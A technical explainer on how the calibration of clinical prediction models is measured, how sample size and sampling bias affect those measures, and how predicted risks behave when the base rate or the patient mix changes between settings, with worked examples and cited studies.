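The choice of calibration measure can change which model ranks higher. Austin and Steyerberg built several models of death within 30 days of a heart attack and tested them on 6,932 later patients. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the lowest Emax, at 0.066, compared with 0.227 for a logistic regression with splines. But the logistic regression had the lower ICI, at 0.013 compared with 0.027. Emax can depend on a part of the curve with very few patients, which also makes it imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the logistic regression's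 Emax ran from 0.076 to 0.437.

Machine-learning researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which in its original form uses groups, or bins, in place of a smooth curve:

ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

*Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, uses this formula with 100 bins because smoothing took too much computing power. It presents the result as comparable to the ICI.

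The ECE depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, it is the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency, so overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others. With one patient per bin, the observed frequency in each bin is 0% or 100%. A model that correctly gives every patient a 10% risk would then have an ECE of about 0.18, since a tenth of the patients would have a gap of 90 points and the rest a gap of 10 points.

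### How far a curve can stray by chance

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated testing a perfectly calibrated model on too few patients. The model predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. For each simulated study, they took 100 patients and generated the outcomes from the model's own predictions, so every predicted risk was correct. On average, 43 of the 100 patients deteriorated.

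The 100 calibration curves drawn this way spread widely around the diagonal. For patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A researcher with only one of these studies could easily have reported that the model seriously underestimated low risks or overestimated high ones.

An older rule of thumb is to use at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it to draw a calibration curve, and at least 100 of each for simpler measures. Riley and colleagues repeated the simulation with larger samples to see how well these sample sizes work.

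| Patients | Patients who deteriorate | Typical spread of the curves, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 |

The sample size was set at 949 patients because that gives a 95% confidence interval about 0.3 wide for the calibration slope. More than doubling the sample narrows the interval only a little.

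The number of events needed for validation depends on the model. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated 500 validation studies for each of many combinations of event rate, sample size and spread of predictions. The slope was hardest to estimate when the predictions were close together, because the tilt of a line is hard to judge from bunched points. With the narrowest spread, the slope's confidence interval was on average more than 1 wide, even with about 500 events. An interval that wide, such as 0.5 to 1.5, is consistent with predictions that are far too extreme, far too moderate or exactly right.

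Snell and colleagues worked out the sample size for testing a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, in a population where 22% have a clot. They needed only 385 patients, 85 with a clot, to estimate the AUC to within about 0.05. Estimating the O/E ratio to within about 10% required 1,379 patients, and estimating the slope to within 0.1 required 2,430, including 531 with a clot. A study large enough to show that a model ranks patients well can therefore be much too small to show whether its predicted risks are right.

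They repeated the calculation for a population with a different mix of patients, of whom 13% had a clot, and the number required rose to 3,156. The problem is worse for rare outcomes. At an event rate of 1%, a study needs 20,000 patients to reach the old minimum of 200 events. In Austin and Steyerberg's simulations at that rate, calibration was hard to judge from samples of 500 or 1,000 patients, which contain only 5 or 10 events on average. When data are this scarce, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope.

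### Why the ICI comes out too high

Random error can push a calibration curve above or below the diagonal, and the ICI counts both as distance. Suppose the real risk equals the predicted risk, but half of all studies put the curve 2 percentage points too high and the other half put it 2 points too low. The average curve is correct, but the average distance from the diagonal is 2 points instead of the true 0.

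Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because taking absolute values folds the negative errors over onto the positive side. If the estimated error at some predicted risk follows a normal distribution with mean e and standard error σ, its average absolute value is

σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

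where π is now the mathematical constant and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If e is 0, this reduces to about 0.8σ, the noise floor, which is the distance that a perfectly calibrated model would show on average. In their example, a true error of 1.0 percentage point looks like 2.5 points on average, while a true error of 4.5 points looks like 4.7. (A standard error of about 3 points reproduces both figures.) Folding does little harm when the curve is several standard errors from the diagonal and the most harm when the model is good.

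They measured the effect using data from the 40,830 patients in the heart attack trial that Riley and colleagues also used. They built one model on 8,830 patients and another on only 500 of those, then tested each on random samples from the other 32,000. They repeated the procedure 100 times. The table gives the average ICI in thousandths, so 10 means 1 percentage point.

| Patients in the test sample | Model built on 8,830 patients | Model built on 500 patients |
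|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 2,000 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| 32,000 | 4.4 | 15.9 |

The better model's ICI fell by two-thirds, although neither the model nor the source of the patients had changed. With 500 test patients, the noise floor was 12.0, so nearly all of the ICI of 13.0 could have been noise. Small samples also hid much of the difference between the models. The poor model's ICI was 3.6 times the better model's with 32,000 test patients, but only 1.5 times with 500.

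The simulations by Snell and colleagues show the same bias. Their thrombosis model was perfectly calibrated, but its average ICI was 20 per thousand with 461 patients and 14 per thousand with 922. Doubling the sample divided the ICI by about 1.4, the square root of 2, as expected if it were all sampling error.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose several corrections. Global inversion, which removed the most bias where the bias was large, shrinks all the estimated errors by the same factor. The factor is set so that folding the shrunken errors would, on average, give the observed ICI. If the observed ICI is no higher than the noise floor, the corrected value is 0. For the better model, the correction lowered the average ICI from 13.0 to 6.7 with 500 test patients and from 4.4 to 3.9 with 32,000.

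The correction removes bias but little of the random error, so a corrected ICI from a small study is still a rough estimate. In simulations of miscalibrated models with loess curves, the average distance between the estimated and the true ICI was 12.7 per thousand before global inversion and 12.4 after it. With another smoother, the distance rose slightly, from 10.9 to 12.0.

### Uncertainty from the development data

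The usual confidence interval treats the model as fixed and accounts only for the limited number of test patients. But a different sample of development patients would have produced different coefficients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, split the uncertainty in a validation result between these two sources.

They used 1,231 patients from one region of the same trial to build a model that predicts death after a heart attack, and tested it on 1,717 patients from another region. They then generated 5,000 alternative versions of the model, with coefficients that the development data could plausibly have produced, and applied each version to the test patients. The variation between versions measures the uncertainty from development. The average sampling variance within a version measures the uncertainty from validation, and the total uncertainty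 is the sum of the two.

The development sample accounted for 78% of the variance in the calibration slope and 57% in the logarithm of the O/E ratio, but only 36% in the AUC. The interval for the slope, 0.91 to 1.34 by the usual method, widened to 0.67 to 1.58. The exact shares depend on the sample sizes. In further tests on the trial data, both samples affected the precision of every calibration measure, so a very large validation study can't remove the uncertainty left by a small development study.

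This matters when researchers want to explain a model's failure. In the development region, 8.0% of patients died. In the test region, 5.5% died, while the average predicted risk was 7.3%. The O/E ratio was 0.76. Its usual interval, 0.63 to 0.92, excludes 1, but the wider interval, 0.56 to 1.02, includes it. A hospital in the test region considering this exact formula can conclude from the usual interval that the formula overestimates risk there. A researcher who wants to conclude that patients in the test region have a lower risk than similar patients in the development region needs the wider interval, because chance errors in the coefficients could account for the difference between observed and predicted deaths.

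### Comparing two settings or groups

Researchers increasingly compare calibration between ethnic groups or hospitals to check whether a model is fair or safe to use elsewhere. Comparing ICIs directly is risky because sampling error raises the ICI more in the smaller group. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite one comparison in which the smallest racial or ethnic group was less than a tenth the size of the largest. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so at that imbalance a perfectly calibrated model would have an ICI about three times as high in the smaller group. Critics could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true difference as noise. The model may really be worse for minority patients, because they are often scarce in the development data.

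*Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model* reports a large gap of this kind for a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return. For recurrence in or near the breast within five years, the ICI was 0.0194 in patients who had drug treatment before surgery and 0.0030 in those who did not. Assuming recurrence was equally common in both groups, noise alone could explain this ratio only if the second group were about 40 times the size of the first. A smaller difference in group size could still explain part of the gap.

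When comparing groups of different sizes, a simple safeguard is to draw repeated random samples from the larger group, each the size of the smaller group, and recalculate the ICI for each sample. Unlike the ICI, O/E ratios keep the direction of the error, but they are also imprecise when there are few events. The variance of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly (1 − observed frequency)/(number of events). If two hospitals each have 100 events and an observed frequency of 10%, their O/E ratios must differ by about 30% for the 95% confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero.

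Another drawback of the ICI is that it measures error in percentage points, so a lower ICI where the disease is rarer is not evidence that the model works better there. A model that predicts twice every patient's real risk has an ICI of 0.20 where that risk is 20%, but only 0.01 where it is 1%.

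## Theory: the disease becomes rarer but looks the same

Suppose a disease becomes less common, but symptoms and test results stay the same both among people who have it and among people who don't. Only the base rate, the proportion of patients who have the disease, has changed. Statisticians call this prior-probability shift, because the base rate is the probability of disease prior to any information about the patient. Machine-learning researchers often call it label shift, where the label is the outcome.

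When the disease becomes rarer in this way, a previously calibrated model overestimates every patient's risk. Bayes' theorem gives an exact correction using only the old and new base rates.

### One test at two base rates

In a simple example, a model has one predictor, a test result. The test is positive in 80% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 80% of patients without it (its specificity). Researchers build the model in a clinic where 30% of the 1,000 patients have the disease. A second clinic, where only 10% of the 1,000 patients have it, then adopts the model.

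| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test, disease | 240 | 80 |
| Positive test, no disease | 140 | 180 |
| Negative test, disease | 60 | 20 |
| Negative test, no disease | 560 | 720 |
| Real risk after a positive test | 240/380 = 63.2% | 80/260 = 30.8% |
| Real risk after a negative test | 60/620 = 9.7% | 20/740 = 2.7% |

The model learns the risks in the first column, 63.2% and 9.7%. These risks are calibrated in the clinic where researchers built the model, and the predicted total of 300 cases there is correct.

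Among 1,000 patients at a base rate of 10%, the test is as accurate as before, correctly identifying 80 of the 100 patients with the disease and 720 of the 900 without it. But a patient who tests positive is now much less likely to have the disease, because there are fewer true positives and more false ones. The model still assigns a risk of 63.2% to the 260 patients who test positive and 9.7% to the 740 who test negative. It therefore predicts 164 + 72 = 236 cases, but only 100 occur, giving an O/E ratio of 0.42.

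The O/E ratio is higher than 0.33, even though the disease is a third as common, because fewer patients test positive in the second clinic, which lowers the average prediction from 30% to 23.6%. A better test would lower it further. The model would predict 144 cases with a test that had 95% sensitivity and specificity, 100 with a perfect test, and still 300 with a useless one. The same change in base rate can therefore produce very different O/E ratios in different models.

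### Deriving the correction

Let x stand for a patient's characteristics and b for the old base rate. P(x | disease) is the share of patients with the disease who have those characteristics, and P(x) is the share of all patients who have them. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a patient with characteristics x has the disease:

P(disease | x) = P(x | disease) × b / P(x)

The probability that the patient doesn't have it is:

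P(no disease | x) = P(x | no disease) × (1 − b) / P(x)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds of disease, and P(x) cancels:

odds of disease = [P(x | disease) / P(x | no disease)] × [b / (1 − b)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, or LR. It measures how much more common these characteristics are in patients with the disease than in patients without it. For a positive test it is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and for a negative test it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The second bracket is the odds form of the base rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

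logit(old risk) = log LR + logit(b)

Now let the base rate change to b′. If patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it, the likelihood ratio is unchanged:

logit(new risk) = log LR + logit(b′)

Subtracting one line from the other removes the likelihood ratio:

**logit(new risk) = logit(old risk) − logit(b) + logit(b′)**

When disease frequency falls from 30% to 10%, the log-odds change by logit(0.10) − logit(0.30) = −2.20 + 0.85 = −1.35. After a positive test, they fall from 0.54 to −0.81, which is a risk of 30.8%. After a negative test, they fall from −2.23 to −3.58, which is a risk of 2.7%. Both risks match the patient counts in the table.

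The correction does not depend on the patient's characteristics, so every patient gets the same shift. P(x) differs between the clinics (38% of patients test positive in one and 26% in the other), but calculating the correction does not require it.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived the same correction in terms of probabilities and described it as well known. They multiply the predicted probability of disease by b′/b and the probability of no disease by (1 − b′)/(1 − b), then rescale both to add up to 1. For the positive test, 0.632 × 1/3 = 0.211 and 0.368 × 9/7 = 0.474, so the corrected probability of disease is 0.211/(0.211 + 0.474) = 30.8%, as before.

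The result doesn't depend on the type of model. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stressed that it concerns true probabilities and doesn't require a patient's characteristics to be independent, so fever and a raised white cell count can be correlated. The correction needs only the model's predictions and the two base rates, which means it works even when nobody can write the model out as an equation. With the odds multiplied by k, here e^−1.35 = 0.26, a prediction p becomes kp/(1 − p + kp).

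*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) presents models that predict whether an infection will respond to a given antibiotic, built with data from four American medical centres. An experimental web application from the same project already offers hospitals this correction. A hospital enters its own rate of resistance, and the application divides the patient's predicted odds by the odds at the old rate, which leaves the likelihood ratio, then multiplies that ratio by the odds at the local rate.

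### Discrimination and the calibration curve

Sensitivity is calculated only among patients with the disease, and specificity only among patients without it, so changing the relative size of the two groups affects neither.

The same goes for the AUC. For a random patient with the disease and a random patient without it, the chance that the first tests positive and the second negative is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that both get the same result is 0.32, and ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. This calculation doesn't use the base rate, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would miss the overestimation.

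The calibration slope doesn't change either. The predicted log-odds for the two test results differ by 2.77, and the correct log-odds differ by the same amount at either base rate, so the slope is 2.77/2.77 = 1. The calibration intercept is −1.35, equal to the full shift in log-odds.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) shows the same thing in a simulation where the predictor has many possible values. Each simulated patient has one measurement, drawn from a bell curve centred on 1 for patients with the disease and on 0 for the others. The base rate is 20% in a screening programme, 33% in general practice and 50% in hospital. For a patient whose measurement is 1, the correct risks in those settings are 29%, 45% and 62%. A model built on the screening data gives 29% in all three settings, so this time it underestimates risk in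 the other two, but its AUC is about 0.76 in each.

For the move from 30% to 10%, the test has only two points on its calibration curve: 63.2% predicted against 30.8% observed, and 9.7% against 2.7%. A model with a full range of predictions would have this curve:

| Predicted risk | Correct risk at the new base rate | Overestimate, in percentage points | Predicted risk divided by correct risk |
|---|---|---|---|
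| 5% | 1.3% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 10.0% | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 20.6% | 29.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 37.7% | 32.3 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 70.0% | 20.0 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 96.2% | 2.8 | 1.0 |

A constant error in log-odds makes the curve bow away from the diagonal. The gap here is largest for predictions near 66%, where it reaches 33 percentage points. On log-odds axes, the curve would be a straight line parallel to the diagonal and 1.35 below it.

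This shape is easy to misread when most patients have low predictions. Below about 30%, the curve is much flatter than the diagonal, so it can look like the curve of a model whose predictions are too extreme. The calibration slope distinguishes the two cases, at least in a large sample, because it stays at 1 when only the disease frequency changes.

### Why multiplying by the O/E ratio goes wrong

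Multiplying every prediction by the O/E ratio of 0.42 corrects the predicted total but not the risk in each test group. The predictions fall from 63.2% to 26.8% after a positive test and from 9.7% to 4.1% after a negative one. They now add up to the correct total of 100 cases, with 70 predicted among patients who test positive and 30 among those who test negative. The actual numbers are 80 and 20, so the predicted risk is 4 percentage points too low after a positive test and 1.5 times as high as it should be after a negative one.

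The correct multiplier for the risk differs between patients. It is 30.8/63.2 = 0.49 after a positive test and 2.7/9.7 = 0.28 after a negative one, and the O/E ratio lies between them. When a risk is small, its odds are almost equal to the risk itself, so multiplying the odds by 0.26 cuts the risk to nearly a quarter. When a risk is close to 100%, the same multiplication hardly lowers it. For example, it raises a 1% chance of being healthy to just under 4%, so the risk falls only from 99% to about 96%.

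Dividing every prediction by three, because the disease is a third as common, is worse. It gives 21.1% and 3.2%, and a total of only 79 cases. Unlike the calculation by Saerens and colleagues, it scales down the probability of disease without scaling up the probability of no disease.

Multiplication can also produce impossible risks when a disease becomes more common. If researchers had built the model at the 10% base rate and then moved it to the clinic with 30%, its predictions would add up to 134 cases where 300 occur, an O/E ratio of 2.24. Multiplying by 2.24 would turn any prediction above 45% into a risk of more than 100%, while a shift in log-odds always keeps risks below 100%.

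### Two groups in one clinic

Prior-probability shift can exist inside a single hospital. Suppose the two sets of 1,000 patients are men and women at the same hospital, and the disease affects 30% of the men and 10% of the women. Researchers who build one model on all 2,000 patients, without using sex as a predictor, will find 320 cases among the 640 people who test positive and 80 among the 1,360 who test negative. The model therefore predicts a risk of 50% after a positive test and 5.9% after a negative test.

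The model is perfectly calibrated for the clinic as a whole, but it gives every patient the wrong risk. It assigns a 50% risk to anyone who tests positive, when the actual risk is 63.2% for men and 30.8% for women. An audit that compared only error rates would pass the model, because the test is equally sensitive and specific in both sexes.

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when base rates differ between two groups, predictions can't be calibrated in each group if the predicted risks have the same distribution in both groups among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it. The exception is a model that separates the sick from the healthy perfectly. Calibrating the model in this section for both sexes means giving men and women different risks for the same result. With a single treatment threshold,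 their error rates can then differ.

### The case of sore throats

Several prediction rules use symptoms and signs to estimate the chance that streptococcal bacteria are causing a sore throat, which matters because antibiotics can treat bacterial infections but not viral ones. In *The importance of disease prevalence in transporting clinical prediction rules* (1986), Poses, Cebul and colleagues tested such rules on 310 adults in primary care, where the infection was rarer than in the settings the rules came from. The rules overestimated the risk, and the researchers argued that doctors should consider the local base rate before relying on them.

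According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, a companion study by Cebul and Poses, also of 310 adults, found only 15 with a positive throat culture, or 5%. One of the rules it tested, the Centor score, came from a study in which 17.1% had a positive culture. By the formula, moving from 17.1% to 15 in 310 requires a shift of −1.40, almost the same as in the worked example. A predicted risk of 50% should become 20%, and one of 10% should become 2.7%.

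Fifteen cases are enough to show that a rule built at 17.1% prevalence predicts too many infections, but far too few to test whether its sensitivity has stayed the same. For example, a treatment rule based on another model, by Walsh, identified 12 of the 15 infected patients, a sensitivity of 80% with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 95%.

*Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care*, a later systematic review, made a broader check by pooling studies of the Centor score, which runs from 0 to 4. It split the studies by whether the infection's prevalence was above or below 17.1%. The table gives the E/O ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

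| Centor score | Infection more common than 17.1% | Infection less common |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.42 (0.25 to 0.70) | 1.11 (0.72 to 1.71) |
| 2–3 | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.98) | 1.43 (1.07 to 1.91) |
| 4 | 1.13 (0.89 to 1.43) | 1.20 (0.85 to 1.70) |

Most of these results fit the theory. Where the infection was more common, the score predicted too few cases among patients with low and middling scores. The relative error was larger at the lowest scores, as expected if everyone's log-odds rise by the same amount. Where the infection was less common, the score predicted too many cases.

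The bottom row fits less well. If only the base rate differed, the ratio in the middle column would approach 1 as the score rises but never exceed it, but at a score of 4 it is 1.13. The interval extends down to 0.89, so this could be chance, or the highest score may have been weaker evidence of infection in those studies than in the original one.

### What has to be true

The formula is exact if the likelihood ratio for every set of characteristics is the same in both settings. The usual assumption, which guarantees this, is that patients with the disease have the same mix of characteristics in both settings, and so do patients without it. Both parts of this assumption are demanding. For example, if the new clinic sees many patients with another illness that causes the same symptoms, those symptoms become weaker evidence of the disease and the formula fails, even though the disease hasn't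 changed.

The assumption about the mix of characteristics is stricter than the formula needs. Suppose that in the new clinic half of each group, sick and healthy, gets an unclear test result, and the rest of each group gets positive and negative results in the same proportions as before. A positive result still has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the corrected risk of 30.8% is still right. But the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.725, because an unclear result doesn't help distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Stable sensitivity, specificity and AUC require the same mix of characteristics within each group.

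If a hospital cares only about moderate calibration, it is enough for the predicted risks to keep the same distribution among patients with the disease and among patients without it. The distributions of individual characteristics can change, as long as the changes cancel out in the predictions.

The assumption is safest when researchers change the base rate themselves. In a case-control study, they recruit fixed numbers of people with and without the disease, often half and half. Saerens and colleagues point out that if the researchers select people only by disease status, and not by their characteristics, the mix of characteristics within each group stays the same. A model built on a half-and-half sample gives risks for a base rate of 50%. If the real base rate is 5%, the shift in log-odds is −2.94, and a predicted risk of 90% should be corrected to 32%.

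Outside such studies, the case for the assumption depends on the direction of causation. Van Amsterdam argues that it suits diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. A heart attack causes chest pain and changes on an electrocardiogram, perhaps in much the same way whether heart attacks are common or rare among arriving patients. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make the same assumption for many clinical models but exclude those that predict the time until an event. In prognosis, characteristics such as age and cholesterol precede the outcome. If the mix of characteristics changes but the risk for people with the same characteristics does not, the change is covariate shift, which needs no correction. Even for a single marker of future disease, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, doubt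 that any plausible mechanism would keep sensitivity and specificity fully constant.

A calibration intercept below 0 and a slope of 1 can occur even when the assumption fails. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a 30% base rate, the test could instead be a marker of a disease that develops later, and a new drug could multiply everyone's odds of developing it by 0.26. There are still 380 positive results, but the risk is now 30.8% after a positive result and 2.7% after a negative one, and 134 people develop the disease. The correct shift is still −1.35. But the base rate has fallen from 30% to 13.4%, for which the formula gives a shift of only −1.02, so its corrected risks of 38.2% and 3.7% are too high. The drug has changed how common the marker is among patients with and without the disease. Of those who develop the disease, 87% now have a positive marker, up from 80%.

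The original predictions must also be well calibrated, because the formula corrects only for the change in base rate. An overfitted model with a calibration slope of 0.8 in its original setting will still have a slope of 0.8 in the new one, with or without the correction.

Finally, both base rates have to be right. The old one is the base rate in the data used to calibrate the model, 30% in the example. Using the model's average prediction in the new clinic, 23.6%, in its place gives a shift of −1.02 and a predicted total of 127 cases instead of 100. The new base rate is usually an estimate, and any error in it affects every patient's predicted risk. If the second clinic believed that 15% of its patients had the disease when 10% did, it would tell patients with a positive test that their risk was 41% instead of 31%.

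## Theory: the patients differ but their risks do not

Suppose a disease affects 5% of younger patients and 25% of older ones, and a model predicts exactly those two risks. In a clinic with 500 younger and 500 older patients, 25 + 125 = 150 people have the disease, a base rate of 15%. In a clinic where 900 of the 1,000 patients are older, 5 + 225 = 230 people have it, a base rate of 23%. The model is calibrated in both clinics. Its average prediction rises from 15% to 23% along with the base rate, because more patients get the higher prediction.

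In covariate shift, the mix of patient characteristics (covariates) changes, but the risk for given characteristics does not. A changed base rate therefore does not prove that a model is miscalibrated. In imaginary clinic A, where this kind of shift occurs, correcting the model with the formula for prior-probability shift would make its predictions too high. The two predictions would rise to 8% and 36%, and the model would predict 333 cases where 230 occur.

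Covariate shift does affect how well the model ranks patients. The table treats being older as a positive test result and adds a third clinic, where only one patient in five is older.

| Share of patients who are older | Base rate | Average prediction | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 9% | 9% | 56% | 84% | 0.70 |
| 1 in 2 | 15% | 15% | 83% | 56% | 0.70 |
| 9 in 10 | 23% | 23% | 98% | 12% | 0.55 |

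When nine in ten patients are older, most pairs of patients get the same prediction, so the model can seldom rank one above the other. For any calibrated model, the AUC depends on how far apart the patients' predicted risks are:

AUC = 0.5 + (average difference in predicted risk between two random patients) / (4 × base rate × (1 − base rate))

With equal numbers of younger and older patients, two random patients belong to different age groups half the time, and their risks then differ by 20 percentage points. The average difference is therefore 10 points, and the AUC is 0.5 + 0.10/(4 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.70. In the clinic with mostly older patients, the average difference is 3.6 points, and the AUC is 0.55.

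This effect can make a model look worse than it is. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe an external validation of 104 cardiovascular models. The median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the new patients, but 0.68 after adjustment for differences in patient characteristics. About a third of the fall came from testing the models on patients who were more similar to each other. The test data came from clinical trials, which often recruit a narrower range of patients than doctors see in ordinary practice.

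### Causes, effects and two theorems

Whether a change in base rate is closer to covariate shift or to prior-probability shift may depend on whether the predictors cause the disease or the disease causes the predictors. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that how a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. If high cholesterol contributes to heart attacks, a town where more people have high cholesterol will have more heart attacks, but the risk at a given cholesterol level need not change. The earlier argument that a heart attack causes much the same symptoms whether heart attacks are common or rare rests on the same assumption.

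Van Amsterdam applied this idea to clinical models, defining a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are while their effects stay the same. For a prognostic model, which usually predicts an effect from its causes, this is a covariate shift. For a diagnostic model, which usually predicts a cause from its effects, it is a prior-probability shift. In the two theorems that follow, X stands for a patient's characteristics, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the predicted risk.

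The first theorem is about predicting effects from causes. It allows P(X) to change between settings but assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, and that every kind of patient in the new setting also occurs in the original one. It also assumes that the model was perfect in the original setting, with f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) for every x. Under these assumptions, the model is perfectly calibrated in the new setting too.

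For patients with characteristics x, the model's error is |f(x) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)|, which is 0 for every kind of patient in the original setting. The new setting has no other kinds of patient, and neither term changes there, so every error is still 0. The ICI, here the average of these errors, is therefore 0 whatever the mix of patients.

The second theorem is about predicting causes from effects. It assumes that P(Y) may change but P(X | Y) does not, and that both settings include patients with and without the disease. Sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, and the AUC, are then the same in both settings, whether or not the model is calibrated. The proof is the same as for a single test. Sensitivity depends only on P(f(X) | Y = 1), specificity only on P(f(X) | Y = 0), and the AUC only on these two distributions, which are the same in both settings.

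The first theorem requires strong calibration because errors that cancel in one mix of patients may not cancel in another. If the age model had predicted a 10% risk for younger patients and 20% for older ones, when the true risks were 5% and 25%, its predicted total would still be right where the two groups were the same size. But among 1,000 patients of whom 900 were older, it would predict 190 cases and 230 would occur.

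The original setting also needs enough patients of each kind, although the theorem requires only that some exist. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a rule fitted to limited data may work well only where the data were plentiful. If researchers had built the age model in the clinic with mostly older patients, they would have had only 100 younger patients, five of them with the disease. Their estimate of the younger patients' risk would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%, and a clinic with mostly younger patients would depend heavily on that estimate.

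Neither theorem proves that the other measure has to change. In the first two rows of the table, the model is calibrated in both clinics and its AUC is 0.70 in both, even though the base rate is 9% in one and 15% in the other. Van Amsterdam argues that if both calibration and discrimination hold steady across settings, the settings can't have been meaningfully different, so it is more reassuring when one changes and the other holds. The two clinics are a counterexample, and Van Amsterdam acknowledges in a footnote that such cases are possible. Comparing the patients' characteristics directly would reveal the difference between the clinics.

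### Three simulated settings and 1,170 validations

The prognostic part of van Amsterdam's simulation draws each patient's real risk from a distribution that differs between a screening programme, general practice and hospital. The outcome then occurs with that probability. The only predictor is the log-odds of the real risk, so P(Y | X) is the same in all three settings. The average risk is 9% in screening and 33% in both general practice and hospital, but risks vary less in hospital, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points compared with 12 in general practice.

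A model built on the screening patients stayed calibrated in the other two settings, but its discrimination changed. With the simulated distributions, a perfect model has an AUC of about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. General practice and hospital have the same base rate, so the difference in AUC between them comes entirely from the spread of the risks. The diagnostic part gave the opposite result.

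A simulation that builds in the assumptions can only confirm the mathematics. Van Amsterdam therefore also used a public database of cardiovascular models, which had enough information on 1,170 external validations of 342 models. For each validation, the measure of change was

δ = (AUC in the validation − AUC in the original study) / (AUC in the original study − 0.5)

so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 gives δ = −0.06/0.30 = −0.2. If diagnostic models really predict causes from effects, δ should vary little beyond sampling error. For prognostic models it should vary more. The variance was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), which means that a typical change in discrimination was nearly three times as large.

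The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models. The F-test used for the comparison assumes that validations are independent, but many of them tested the same model. Diagnostic models could also have steadier AUCs for another reason, such as being tested in hospitals more like the original ones. The database had no numerical results on calibration, so the comparison could not test the claim that matters most for predicted risks, that prognostic models stay calibrated when the case mix changes.

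### Models that combine causes and symptoms

Many diagnostic models use both causes and effects of the disease. The chest pain model, for example, uses age and sex, which affect the risk of coronary disease, and the type of pain, which the disease can produce. Van Amsterdam suggests using only causes or only effects where possible, so that at least one aspect of performance is dependable. But a mixed model can stay calibrated if it includes the right causes.

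Suppose both clinics in the age example also use a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in each age group. These are the correct risks after a positive result:

| Information used | Half of patients older | Nine in ten older |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, positive test | 17% | 17% |
| Older, positive test | 57% | 57% |
| Positive test, age ignored | 41% | 54% |

When the age mix changes, a model that uses only the test needs correcting, but one that also uses age does not, because age accounts for the whole difference in base rate.

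Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, derive the general result. With C for the causes and E for the effects in the model,

P(Y | C, E) = P(Y | C) × P(E | Y) / [sum of the same product over both values of Y]

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on how common the causes are, so the risks stay correct when only P(C) changes. In their example, doctors predict a disease from smoking, genetic predisposition and symptoms, in regions where smoking rates differ. The result fails if the setting changes the symptoms directly, for example because another illness causes the same cough. It also fails if the regions differ in a cause that the model leaves out.

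In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) compared all three kinds of model. They drew a diagram of the causes and consequences of cognitive impairment, used data from 1,737 people in the United States and Canada to estimate the strength of each link, and generated artificial patients from the resulting equations. They then changed the population, for example by lowering its average age from 73 to 35, and measured how much the ICI rose. For logistic regression, the median rise was 0.009 with only direct causes as predictors, 0.300 with only direct consequences and 0.031 with all variables.

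The base rate of impairment hardly changed in this experiment, falling from 70.0% to 68.3%, so a hospital that checked only the base rate would have expected little trouble. But the average score on a standard memory and thinking test rose from 27.3 to 29.6 out of 30, far more than the small fall in impairment can explain, so the relationship between impairment and test scores had also changed. Even if impairment is equally common in two populations, the same score can indicate a different risk of impairment in each.

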